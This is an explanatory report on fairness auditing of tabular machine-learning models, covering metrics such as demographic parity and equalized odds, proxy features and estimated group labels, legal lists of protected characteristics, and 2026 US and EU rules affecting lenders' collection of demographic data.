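# Sensitive features, proxy features and marginalised groups in fairness auditing of tabular machine-learning models

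## What does a fairness audit of a tabular model measure?

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model uses statistics to check whether the model's decisions disadvantage some groups more than others. A tabular model predicts an outcome from a table in which each row is a person and each column is a recorded fact, such as income or postcode. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and employers use them to screen job applications. The auditor groups people by sensitive attributes, such as race, sex or disability, and compares the groups by calculating a few rates for each.

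Attempts to measure fairness predate fairness research in machine learning. Researchers began to write competing definitions of fairness after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, mostly for university admission tests and hiring, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020). That first wave of work ended without agreement on which definition was right or whether fairness should be quantified at all, and both questions remain open.

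### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for a personal loan. Its table has a row for each applicant and a column for each feature, or input to the model: income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. The target is what the model predicts, here whether the applicant will repay. To build the model, the lender takes past loans whose outcome it knows and fits a formula that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of repayment. It then picks a cut-off, say 0.7, and approves everyone who scores at least that much. The approval or refusal is the decision. We distinguish the score from the decision because moving the cut-off can change many decisions without changing the model or any score.

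Of the 1,000 applicants, 800 belong to an ethnic majority and 200 to a minority. The lender approves 480 of the 800 (60%) and 80 of the 200 (40%). An auditor can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and A for the applicant's group, and read the upright bar as "among":

Gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = majority) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = minority) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 20 percentage points

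Impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = minority) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = majority) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

A gap of zero, or a ratio of 1, is called demographic parity or statistical parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to each group's share of the approvals matching its share of the applicants. Here the minority makes up 20% of the applicants but gets 80 of the 560 approvals, or 14%.

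The ratio comes from legal tests of hiring procedures, where a common rule of thumb is that anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. The lender's 0.67 is well below that. But the ratio and the gap can give different impressions. A lender that approved 3% of one group and 2% of the other would also have a ratio of 0.67, but a gap of only one percentage point. It is safer to report both, along with the approval rates.

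Both figures detect unequal access to the loan, whatever the cause. Neither requires knowing who would have repaid, which is why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) recommends demographic parity for fields such as credit and employment, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. However, Caton and Haas point out that the comparison ignores real differences between the groups.

An auditor can allow for some of those differences by comparing similar applicants. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example that men and women with identical credit scores should have the same chance of loan approval, a criterion called conditional demographic parity. Suppose the lender's auditor compares applicants within two income bands. The higher band holds 480 majority and 40 minority applicants, and the lender approves 80% of each group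 (384 and 32). The lower band holds 320 and 160, and the lender approves 30% of each (96 and 48). The gap within each band is zero, but total approvals are still 480 and 80, and the overall gap is still 20 points. Whether the equal rates within bands justify the overall gap depends on whether income is a fair basis for the decision, which the auditor cannot calculate from the table.

### Errors and scores

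Now suppose, unrealistically, that the auditor knows which of the 1,000 applicants would repay, including those the lender turned down.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 120 |
| Would repay, and lender approves | 450 | 72 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 80 |
| Would not repay, but lender approves | 30 | 8 |

Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. The true-positive rate is the share of such people whom the lender approves:

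True-positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), which is 450 ÷ 600 = 75% for the majority and 72 ÷ 120 = 60% for the minority

The gap of 15 points detects creditworthy people losing out more often in one group than in the other. When it is zero, the model satisfies equal opportunity. The false-positive rate is the same calculation for people who would not repay:

False-positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), which is 30 ÷ 200 = 15% for the majority and 8 ÷ 80 = 10% for the minority

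This gap is 5 points, and it shows whether a lender approves bad risks more readily in one group than in another. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero. Research papers such as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) usually report these gaps as absolute values, which don't show which group has the higher rate. An auditor will want to keep that information. Terminology also varies between papers. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) uses "false positive" for a qualified applicant whom the lender refuses, the reverse of the usual convention.

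A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 720 people who would repay. Its true-positive rate would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would approve 75% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and this 15-point gap would violate demographic parity.

Calibration concerns the score and ignores the cut-off. Writing S for the score:

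P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

A calibration check detects when the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in different groups. If 70 of 100 majority applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, the score is right for them. If 34 of 40 minority applicants with the same score repay (85%), the model underestimates their chance of repaying, and some minority applicants just below the cut-off are better risks than majority applicants just above it. A looser version requires only that people with equal scores repay equally often in each group, even if that rate differs from the score. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) relies mainly on calibration because it deals with clinical risk models, where people act on the predicted risk itself.

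Predictive parity is similar to calibration but applies only to the decision. It compares the share of approved applicants who repay in each group, here 450 of 480 (94%) and 72 of 80 (90%). Calibration has to hold at every score, so a model can pass one test and fail the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) corrects some earlier papers on this point. It also describes the dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, answered criticism by arguing that such a scale should be judged by predictive values rather than true- and false-positive rates.

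The choice of measure matters because the measures conflict. Suppose the lender equalises its error rates, so that the minority also gets a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 15%. It would then approve 90 of the 120 minority applicants who would repay and 12 of the 80 who would not. The minority's approval rate would be 51%, still 9 points below the majority's 60%. Of the approved minority applicants, 88% would repay, against 94% for the majority, so predictive parity would be slightly further off than before. These gaps remain because 75% of majority applicants would repay, compared with 60% of minority applicants. While that difference lasts, an imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures at once, and the auditor has to decide which disparity matters for the lending decision.

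A real lender also learns about repayment only from the 560 people it approved, so it can calculate the 94% and the 90% but not the 75% and the 60%, which depend on applicants who never got a loan. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used 14 standard datasets to test how far this and two other data flaws could shift common fairness measures. Demographic parity shifted least and predictive parity most. An auditor in credit therefore has a good practical reason to begin with approval rates, even where error rates are closer to what people mean by fairness.

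### Why every measure needs a group label

Each formula above conditions on the group, A, so an auditor needs the group column to compute any of them. Fawkes and colleagues describe a setting in which the auditor has only the group, the true outcome and the prediction, without the applicants' features or the workings of the model. Those three columns are enough to measure equalized odds. Demographic parity requires only the group and the decision, while calibration requires the group, the true outcome and the score.

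A model can score applicants without their ethnicity, but an auditor needs it to compare approval rates between ethnic groups. The lender may have left ethnicity out of the model's inputs in the hope of making the model fair, an approach usually called fairness through unawareness, and may never have recorded it. Without this data, the auditor can compute only the overall approval rate, which is 56% (560 of 1,000 applicants). Even a reliable total of 200 minority applicants hardly helps, because the approvals could include none of them or all of them. The gap in approval rates could be anywhere from 70 points against the minority to 55 points in its favour.

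### Three things called "proxy"

The word "proxy" turns up throughout the literature on auditing, with three meanings that are easy to confuse.

A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a sensitive attribute without recording it directly. Postcode is the standard example, since where people live often correlates with their ethnicity. Caton and Haas list others, including occupation and working hours as proxies for gender.

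An estimated group label is an auditor's guess at an attribute that nobody recorded. US regulators have made such guesses from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Many sources call the result "proxy race". The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) uses "proxy" in two senses. "Proxies" are lending criteria that stand in for protected characteristics, while "proxy analysis" is a lender's attempt to estimate which groups its applicants belong to. The same surname could be a feature in one company's model and be used to estimate group labels in an audit of another's.

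A proxy target stands in for what one wants to predict. Fawkes and colleagues describe an employer that wants good employees and trains its model on performance reviews, which are often biased. The lender similarly uses default within a fixed period to measure creditworthiness. If the target is skewed against a group, a model can pass every error-rate test above and still be unfair, because those tests measure errors against the target itself. This problem is serious but separate from the subject here, which is proxy features and estimated group labels.

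### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two concepts of discrimination. Both apply to protected characteristics, the sensitive attributes on which the law forbids discrimination in a given place and sector. One, disparate treatment, is deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. A lender that set a higher cut-off for minority applicants would be doing this, whatever its approval rates.

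A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. The lender's single cut-off of 0.7 might have a disparate impact if it produced the 40% approval rate and the lender had no good business reason for using it.

The legal test asks whether a disproportionate effect is "without sufficient justification", which the impact ratio does not measure. Papers such as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) nevertheless call this ratio "disparate impact" and use 0.8 as the pass mark. In court, as Kumar and colleagues explain, showing a disproportionate effect is only the first step. The defendant can answer that the policy is a business necessity, and the plaintiff can reply that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Courts in credit cases have also tended to want a comparison of qualified applicants, which is closer to equal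 opportunity than to demographic parity. An impact ratio of 0.67 is therefore evidence of unlawful discrimination, but far from enough to establish it.

In credit, the disparate impact doctrine is now in dispute. The CFPB's rule, published in April 2026, removed disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB argued mainly that the Act has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the employment and housing statutes under which the Supreme Court has accepted such claims. Opponents replied that Congress had meant courts to look at effects, and cited a 1976 Senate report. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act covers disparate impact. In October 2026 two organisations sued to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law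 Center, which represents them. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion still counts as discrimination if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a protected group. The rule doesn't change what an auditor measures, but the regulator no longer counts an unintended gap against the lender under this Act.

### The steps of an audit

For the lender, an audit would run roughly as follows.

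1. Choose the sensitive attributes. The example has only ethnicity, but a real audit of a lender would normally cover sex and age as well.
2. Obtain a group label for each applicant, from existing records, from the applicants themselves or by estimation.
3. Check the features, to find out which columns carry information about the chosen attributes and how much they move the score.
4. Form the groups. The 200 minority applicants may come from several communities with little in common, and an intersectional subgroup, such as minority women over 60, may contain only a few people.
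5. Compute the disparities. It helps to fix the measures before anyone has seen the results, since with this many to choose from there is nearly always a flattering one.
6. Report the rates and the number of people behind each, where the labels came from, and which groups were too small to measure.

In practice the auditor will return to earlier steps. For example, they may go back to step 2 for more data if a group turns out at step 4 to have nine members, or reconsider the choice made at step 1 if postcode tracks religion as closely as it tracks ethnicity.

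## Which characteristics should an audit treat as sensitive?

Most auditors begin with the characteristics that the law protects. These differ by country and sector, so a US bank would use one list to audit its loans, another to audit its hiring, and a third if it opened a branch in London.

### What the legal lists contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lists the protected characteristics for US credit. Its opening section, *Authority, scope and purpose* in the eCFR, bars lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, provided the applicant is able to enter a contract. It also bars them from discriminating against people because some of their income comes from public assistance, or because they have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The list omits disability, but for housing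 loans the Fair Housing Act adds disability and familial status, according to a manual from the Indiana Bankers Association. A bank could therefore need to audit its mortgages for an attribute that Regulation B does not require it to consider for personal loans.

The CFPB's 2026 rule, which removed disparate impact from Regulation B, took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, identifies three major changes, none of them to the list of protected characteristics.

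US employers have a different list. *Employees & Applicants*, a page from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, names race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy, gender identity and sexual orientation), national origin, disability, genetic information and age (40 or older).

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 covers both lending and hiring. Section 4 lists nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. EU equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though they cover some of these only in employment.

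The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own list in Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*. It covers data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person.

| Attribute | US credit (Regulation B) | US employment | EU equality directives | UK Equality Act | GDPR Article 9 |
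|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | 40 and over | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | As health data |
| Sexual orientation | Not named | As part of sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No | No | Marriage and civil partnership | No |
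| Genetic information | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Public assistance income | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trade union membership | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Sex and age are missing from the last column because Article 9 restricts which data an organisation may handle, whereas equality law restricts the grounds on which it may treat people differently. An EU lender that used Article 9 as its list of sensitive attributes would never compare men with women. Article 9 matters to auditors mainly because it makes some of the labels they need harder to collect.

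Caste and homelessness appear on none of these lists, although a claimant might argue that caste is part of ethnic origin. The closest any of them comes to covering low income is Regulation B's protection for people on public assistance. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is broader. It is open-ended, and its examples include property, birth and social origin.

Income also shows why an auditor cannot add every disadvantage to the list. A credit model is supposed to use income, and a lender that approved rich and poor applicants at the same rate would be ignoring their ability to repay. It could still be worth checking whether, among applicants who would have repaid, the model turns down poorer ones more often.

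### How auditors go beyond the lists

Caton and Haas note that few researchers have tried to establish whether variables outside the legal lists, or rare combinations of variables, also need protection. In practice, an auditor has to rely on other evidence, starting with the history of harm in the sector. In US lending, that history includes redlining, when banks refused to invest in neighbourhoods marked in red on maps. Most of these neighbourhoods had many residents of colour. In education, *Intersectional Bias in Public Datasets* (Serban, 2024), a master's thesis from Graz University of Technology, describes an algorithm that assigned exam grades partly from students' earlier grades. It was biased against high achievers at schools in poorer neighbourhoods, and predicted that some native Spanish speakers would fail Spanish. None of the lists above includes attending a school in a poor area.

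Affected people can point to harms that the table does not show. Suppose a lender's online form rejects anyone without a fixed address. Homeless applicants would never appear in the data, so no calculation on it would reveal that they were rejected. A debt adviser or a homelessness charity might already know about the problem.

An audit can consult "stakeholders" without consulting marginalised groups. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a study of models that predicted customers' spending in different industries, using synthetic Mastercard data. The researchers had only three sensitive attributes: gender, ethnicity and age. But three gender categories, seven ethnic categories and two age bands make 42 combinations, which across nine industries gives 378 rates to compare. The researchers recommended ranking or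 weighting the attributes, possibly together with the model's stakeholders, in line with "business objectives and priorities". That would make the work manageable, but a group of little commercial interest could easily end up at the bottom of the ranking.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in the specific context, and the specific risks of harm to them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It must also cover human oversight and what the organisation will do if those risks materialise. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the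 assessment when circumstances change.

The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the systems in the Act's Annex III. It also applies to anyone using a system to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private lender in the EU would therefore have to carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer screening job applicants would not, even though the Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

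Article 27 does not limit the groups to those with protected characteristics, so a lender could name homeless applicants or people with irregular incomes. It does not require the lender to consult those people, though the Act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups.

### Ranking columns by their link to the outcome

Some researchers want to use the data to help choose sensitive features. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, define sensitive features as those that lead to disparate outcomes. They try to predict which columns will do so before training a model, by measuring how strongly each column depends on the recorded outcome.

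1. Turn each category into its own yes/no column. Race, for example, becomes "Black or not", "white or not" and so on.
2. For each column, calculate how similar every pair of people is. With n people, the similarity between values zᵢ and zⱼ is exp(−(zᵢ − zⱼ)²/n). The results form an n-by-n table called a kernel matrix, K. Do the same for the outcome.
3. Centre both matrices by subtracting row and column averages. Multiplying them and summing the diagonal of the product gives, after scaling, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It is high when people who are alike in the column also tend to have the same outcome.
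4. Normalise, because the raw figure depends on the units of measurement. Writing K̃ for a centred matrix, calculate R = K̃(K̃ + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a very small number such as 0.000001. The column's score is the sum of the diagonal of R(column) × R(outcome).
5. If a column has three or more categories, use the highest score among them.
6. Take the median score of all the columns as the threshold. Flag a column if it scores at least that much and a person has already marked it as a candidate. Report its highest-scoring category as the harmed group.

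The researchers tried this on four public datasets. The table shows the columns that they or earlier researchers treated as possibly sensitive.

| Dataset | Outcome | Threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Earns over $50,000 | 0.0642 | Marital status, relationship | Race, sex, age |
| COMPAS | Reoffends | 0.0390 | Race, age | Sex |
| US law students | Passes the bar exam | 0.0635 | Race | Sex |
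| Taiwanese credit | Defaults | 0.2789 | None | Sex, education, marital status |

To check the scores, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and measured gaps in true-positive rates, false-positive rates and accuracy. Columns with higher scores tended to have larger gaps in all four datasets. A second, simpler kernel gave consistent results. So the method seems to predict reasonably well, and with little computation, where a model will show large gaps in error rates. The researchers go further and conclude that some features usually considered sensitive need not be off limits because they do not lead to disparities.

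### Why a high or low score does not settle the matter

A column can be strongly linked to the outcome without being sensitive. In the Adult data, capital gains, capital losses, education and weekly working hours also scored above the threshold. Pelegrina and colleagues set education and working hours aside because they saw no fairness concern in dividing people by them. Yet they listed education as a sensitive feature in the Taiwanese data. That may be reasonable, since the two datasets concern different decisions, but both choices were human judgements. A column cannot be flagged, whatever its score, unless someone has marked it as a candidate.

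The threshold is also a problem because it is a median, so it depends on the other columns in the table. In the Taiwanese data, 18 of the 23 columns record past bills and payments, many of them closely tied to default. The threshold there is more than four times as high as in any of the other three datasets, where a score of 0.1 would have been enough to flag a column. A company that wanted to keep a column from being flagged could add several strong predictors to the table.

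The score also measures only how different a group's outcomes are, not whether they are better or worse. In the Adult data, which is about high earnings, the highest scores came from separating married people from everyone else and husbands from everyone else, although husbands are unlikely to be the harmed group.

The most serious problem for an audit concerns small groups. For a yes/no column and a yes/no outcome, the score with the simpler kernel is almost exactly the square of the ordinary correlation, which works out as:

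Score ≈ p(1 − p)Δ² ÷ q(1 − q)

Here p is the group's share of the population, Δ is the gap in outcomes between the group and everyone else, and q is the overall outcome rate. In a loan book where 72% of people repay, a group whose repayment rate is 30 points below everyone else's scores 0.11 if it is half the population, but only 0.004 if it is 1%. The ethnic minority in the earlier lending example was 20% of applicants, with a repayment rate of 60% against 75% for other applicants. It would score 0.018, less than half the lowest threshold in the table. The comparison is rough because those thresholds come from the other kernel, but a substantial minority with a 15-point gap could go unflagged.

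A low score can also mislead because the method uses only outcomes, and a model can treat a group badly even when the group's outcomes are average. Suppose minority applicants repay as often as others, so their score is zero. If the lender's features predict repayment less well for them, perhaps because their credit histories are shorter, the model may still refuse a larger share of the minority applicants who would have repaid. An auditor has to test the model's decisions to find this.

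### What semi-automated tools achieve

Serban tested a tool that begins with column names instead of outcomes. To find sensitive columns, it uses Fairlens, an open-source toolkit with a dictionary of terms for eight attributes, including age, gender, ethnicity and disability. It then adds columns that correlate with these, ranks them all on six measures and sums the ranks. Serban took up to five of the top-ranked columns and combined them in pairs to form intersectional subgroups.

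Across four datasets on income, credit, hospital readmission and law exams, the tool found columns outside the usual legal lists, including housing and family income. It ranked housing first in the German credit data, ahead of gender. The model wrongly rated creditworthy people as bad risks more often if they did not own their home. Family income ranked second in the law school data, where students from the poorest families had some of the worst error rates.

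The ranking itself is harder to trust. Several of the six measures describe how evenly people are spread across the categories, which reveals little about how the model treats them. The tool also identifies privileged groups by their size, so in the hospital data it labelled patients over 70 as the privileged age group. One reported correlation is 1.87, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Serban also had to drop three high-ranking columns, one for place of birth and two for diagnoses, because there was no obvious way to divide their codes into groups. Serban concludes that a person still has to review the output.

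The evidence on combinations is mixed. In the hospital data, the share of readmitted patients whom the model missed was acceptably similar across races and across genders, but not across combinations of the two. In the income data, women in the "Other" race category fared badly on two measures, although differences by race alone and by sex alone were acceptable on both. These findings are useful, but an auditor who started from the law would probably have combined race and sex anyway. Serban did not compare the tool's pairs with pairs chosen by a person, so the results do not show that the ranking helps find the right combinations.

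Language models could plausibly improve the first step. A model with access to the dataset's documentation might identify a column called POBC as places of birth, which a dictionary lookup cannot do. An auditor could test this on datasets whose sensitive columns people have already identified, by withholding those labels from the model. But even a tool that perfectly recognised what columns record could not identify which groups a particular lender has treated badly, or find an attribute that the lender never recorded.

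### Fixed lists or a choice for each case

The case for fixed legal lists is that everyone knows the rules in advance. A lender can plan its audit, a regulator can compare lenders, and an applicant who suffers discrimination has a right to enforce. The lender also cannot drop an attribute from the audit because the results look bad. But lists change slowly and leave out people such as the renters in the German credit data.

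Those who favour choosing sensitive attributes case by case argue that a fixed list ignores the decision being made. Pelegrina and colleagues say, for example, that disability should normally be sensitive in hiring, but perhaps not if the job requires certain physical abilities. This approach is dangerous because an employer could decide that disability was not sensitive for a given job, and the audit would then never examine whether the job's physical requirements were necessary. US employment law protects disabled people even when a job is physical, and the EEOC notes that refusing a reasonable accommodation that a disabled worker needs can itself be discrimination.

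Adding attributes has a drawback too, because more comparisons produce more false alarms. With the 378 comparisons in the Mastercard example, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 19 apparent disparities even if none were real. A company could use these false alarms to dismiss a real finding, or a critic could pick out the most striking result.

A sensible compromise is to treat the legal list as a minimum and use context only to add to it. The auditor should write down each addition and the reason for it before seeing any results. A low dependence score would then never justify leaving out a protected characteristic, since the audit can include it and report no disparity. For the lender's personal loans, the list would start with every characteristic that Regulation B protects. Disability would be an obvious addition, and so would housing status if advisers reported that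 people without a permanent address were struggling to get credit.

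## Why are sensitive features often missing when a project starts?

Once the lender has a list of sensitive attributes, it needs a column for each one. For its personal loans, it will probably have age, because it asks for dates of birth, but it is unlikely to have ethnicity, religion or disability. The law prevents lenders from collecting some of this information. Companies also choose not to ask, applicants decline to answer, and old datasets lack the columns. Sometimes a company has the data but keeps it from the people who build the model.

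### What a US lender may ask

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, lenders may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. This amounts to fairness through unawareness, applied to the application form. A lender may ask about age, and may offer a choice of titles such as Ms or Mr if the form marks this as optional. It generally can't ask about marital status when someone applies alone for an unsecured loan, and where it can ask, it may use only the words "married", "unmarried" and "separated". Widowed and divorced applicants therefore count as unmarried, and an audit could not compare them with people who never married.

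By contrast, for many loans secured on a home, lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. Some lenders must also collect these details about the owners of small businesses, though a second CFPB rule narrowed that requirement, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A bank could therefore have these details for its mortgage applicants but not for its personal-loan applicants.

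As an exception to the ban, a lender may ask the forbidden questions to test its own compliance with the Act. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that the law forbids it to hold an answer or a refusal against them. It must also tell them if it will record some details from their appearance or surname when they do not answer. So the lender in the example could lawfully collect ethnicity even for personal loans.

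### What EU law allows since July 2026

Article 9 of the GDPR bans organisations from processing special categories of data, such as ethnicity and health, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but it has to be freely given, and someone who badly needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers processing that serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in law.

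The EU's AI Act originally gave such a basis only to providers of high-risk systems, who develop a system or put their name on it, and not to deployers, who use it. A bank that bought its credit-scoring model from a vendor therefore could not rely on the exception, even though it dealt with the applicants. The vendor could rely on it but would often have had no contact with them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, replaced this with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The preamble explains that bias can arise from how a deployer uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk class can cause it too. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

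For these newly included organisations, the processing must address biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. In every case it must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text sets out six further conditions, which apply to everyone:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
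2. The organisation puts technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
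6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition seems to stop a lender from sharing its labels with an outside auditor, so the auditor might have to send its code to the lender and receive only the totals. The fifth condition could make repeat audits harder, because a lender that corrects a disparity and deletes the labels will need new ones to check whether the correction lasted.

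Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so under Article 10, and the new legal basis lets them start before that duty applies. Article 4a also does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so a lender that relies on it instead of consent still has to find a source for that information.

The European Commission had proposed allowing providers and deployers of all AI systems and models to do this processing "with the appropriate safeguards", according to a summary on IPEX, the EU's interparliamentary document exchange. In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked that the processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards (National Law Review, 2026).

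The final text largely meets those requests. It requires strict necessity throughout, names the kinds of bias that justify the wider permission, and applies all six conditions to everyone. But it still covers every kind of AI system, and it lets organisations judge necessity for themselves, since Article 4a does not require a regulator's approval in advance.

### Why companies avoid asking

The best evidence on why lenders leave the columns for sensitive features empty comes from interviews. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) approached more than 100 people who work on discrimination testing in US finance and interviewed 35 of them, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Each interview lasted up to an hour, and the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped them into themes. They found participants partly through personal contacts and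 interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. Interviewees may also have described their employers' practices generously. The study therefore shows how a testing programme can work, but not how common each practice is.

One lawyer explained that testing for discrimination without a legal mandate could add legal risk. If a lender measures a gap and does nothing about it, a future plaintiff could use the measurement as evidence, and the lender can no longer claim not to have known.

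Another reason not to ask people for their group labels is that the labels can be estimated. The CFPB had published a paper indicating that lenders could use BISG to estimate race, and many participants described it as the industry standard. Black and colleagues argue that regulators' acceptance of estimates created a perverse incentive, because it gave lenders little reason to ask applicants directly. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally lack self-reported race data.

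Lenders have no established way to estimate most other attributes. One vendor said disability data was much harder to collect. An engineer reported that firms mostly tested credit models for race and sex, and had little interest in the other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied. This account cannot be generalised to most firms, since another engineer described a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. Still, it is plausible that companies test the attributes they have labels for, and regulators then get used to seeing only those tests.

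Participants said lenders test mainly because of examinations, in which regulators inspect a lender's practices whether or not anyone has complained. Lawsuits mattered less. One lawyer said the firm would not do the review if there were no legal risk.

### What the 2026 US rule does to the incentive to measure

The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB based the change partly on the wording of the Act. It also argued that a lender that fears liability for unintended gaps may consider race or sex when it sets its policies, which the Act is meant to prevent, and that balancing outcomes by race could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also worried that lenders would avoid new policies, including AI models, that could expand access to credit.

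The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics pointed out that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model produces a disparity that nobody chose. They also complained that the bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent interpretation. Congress amended the Act several times in that period without excluding disparate impact. The bureau replied that only two federal appeals courts had found that the Act covers disparate impact, neither after analysing its text, and that two others had assumed it. The limited case law therefore favours the critics.

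The rule probably weakens the incentive to measure gaps. If the regulator no longer treats an unintended gap as a violation of the Act, an examiner has little reason to ask about it. Before the rule, the bureau had already announced that it would stop pursuing discrimination cases based on statistical evidence alone.

Some supporters of the rule asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It did not forbid lenders from making these estimates, but a cautious lawyer might now advise against it.

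Lenders also face pressure to obtain group labels. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, in *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026), expects lenders to put more effort into finding disparate treatment and discrimination by proxy. That work requires group labels because a lender cannot measure how closely a feature tracks race without some record or estimate of race.

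Other laws still apply. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and the Act applies to mortgages and other loans that are secured by a home or used to buy or improve one. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but that would not undo the court's ruling. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and NCLC describes the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the federal credit Act, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the bureau's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has also asked a court to strike down the bureau's rule, in a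 lawsuit that began before the rule took effect.

The incentive is therefore likely to be weakest for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states whose laws do not cover disparate impact. Regulation B also restricts lenders from collecting labels for these types of credit. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, have the data and still have a legal reason to use it.

### The wall between modellers and testers

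Even when a lender has group labels, the people who build the model may never see them. Many participants told Black and colleagues that one team builds the model, while a separate compliance team tests it for discrimination and is the only one with access to the demographic data. Lenders restrict access to avoid disparate treatment, since modellers who cannot see applicants' race cannot put it into the model.

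In some firms, the modellers could not see the test results either. One engineer said modellers were told only to change the model and had to guess how. Several participants thought this arrangement no longer worked for larger, more complex models, though it may have been tolerable with small ones that a team could rebuild quickly. One participant had left a job partly because of this arrangement.

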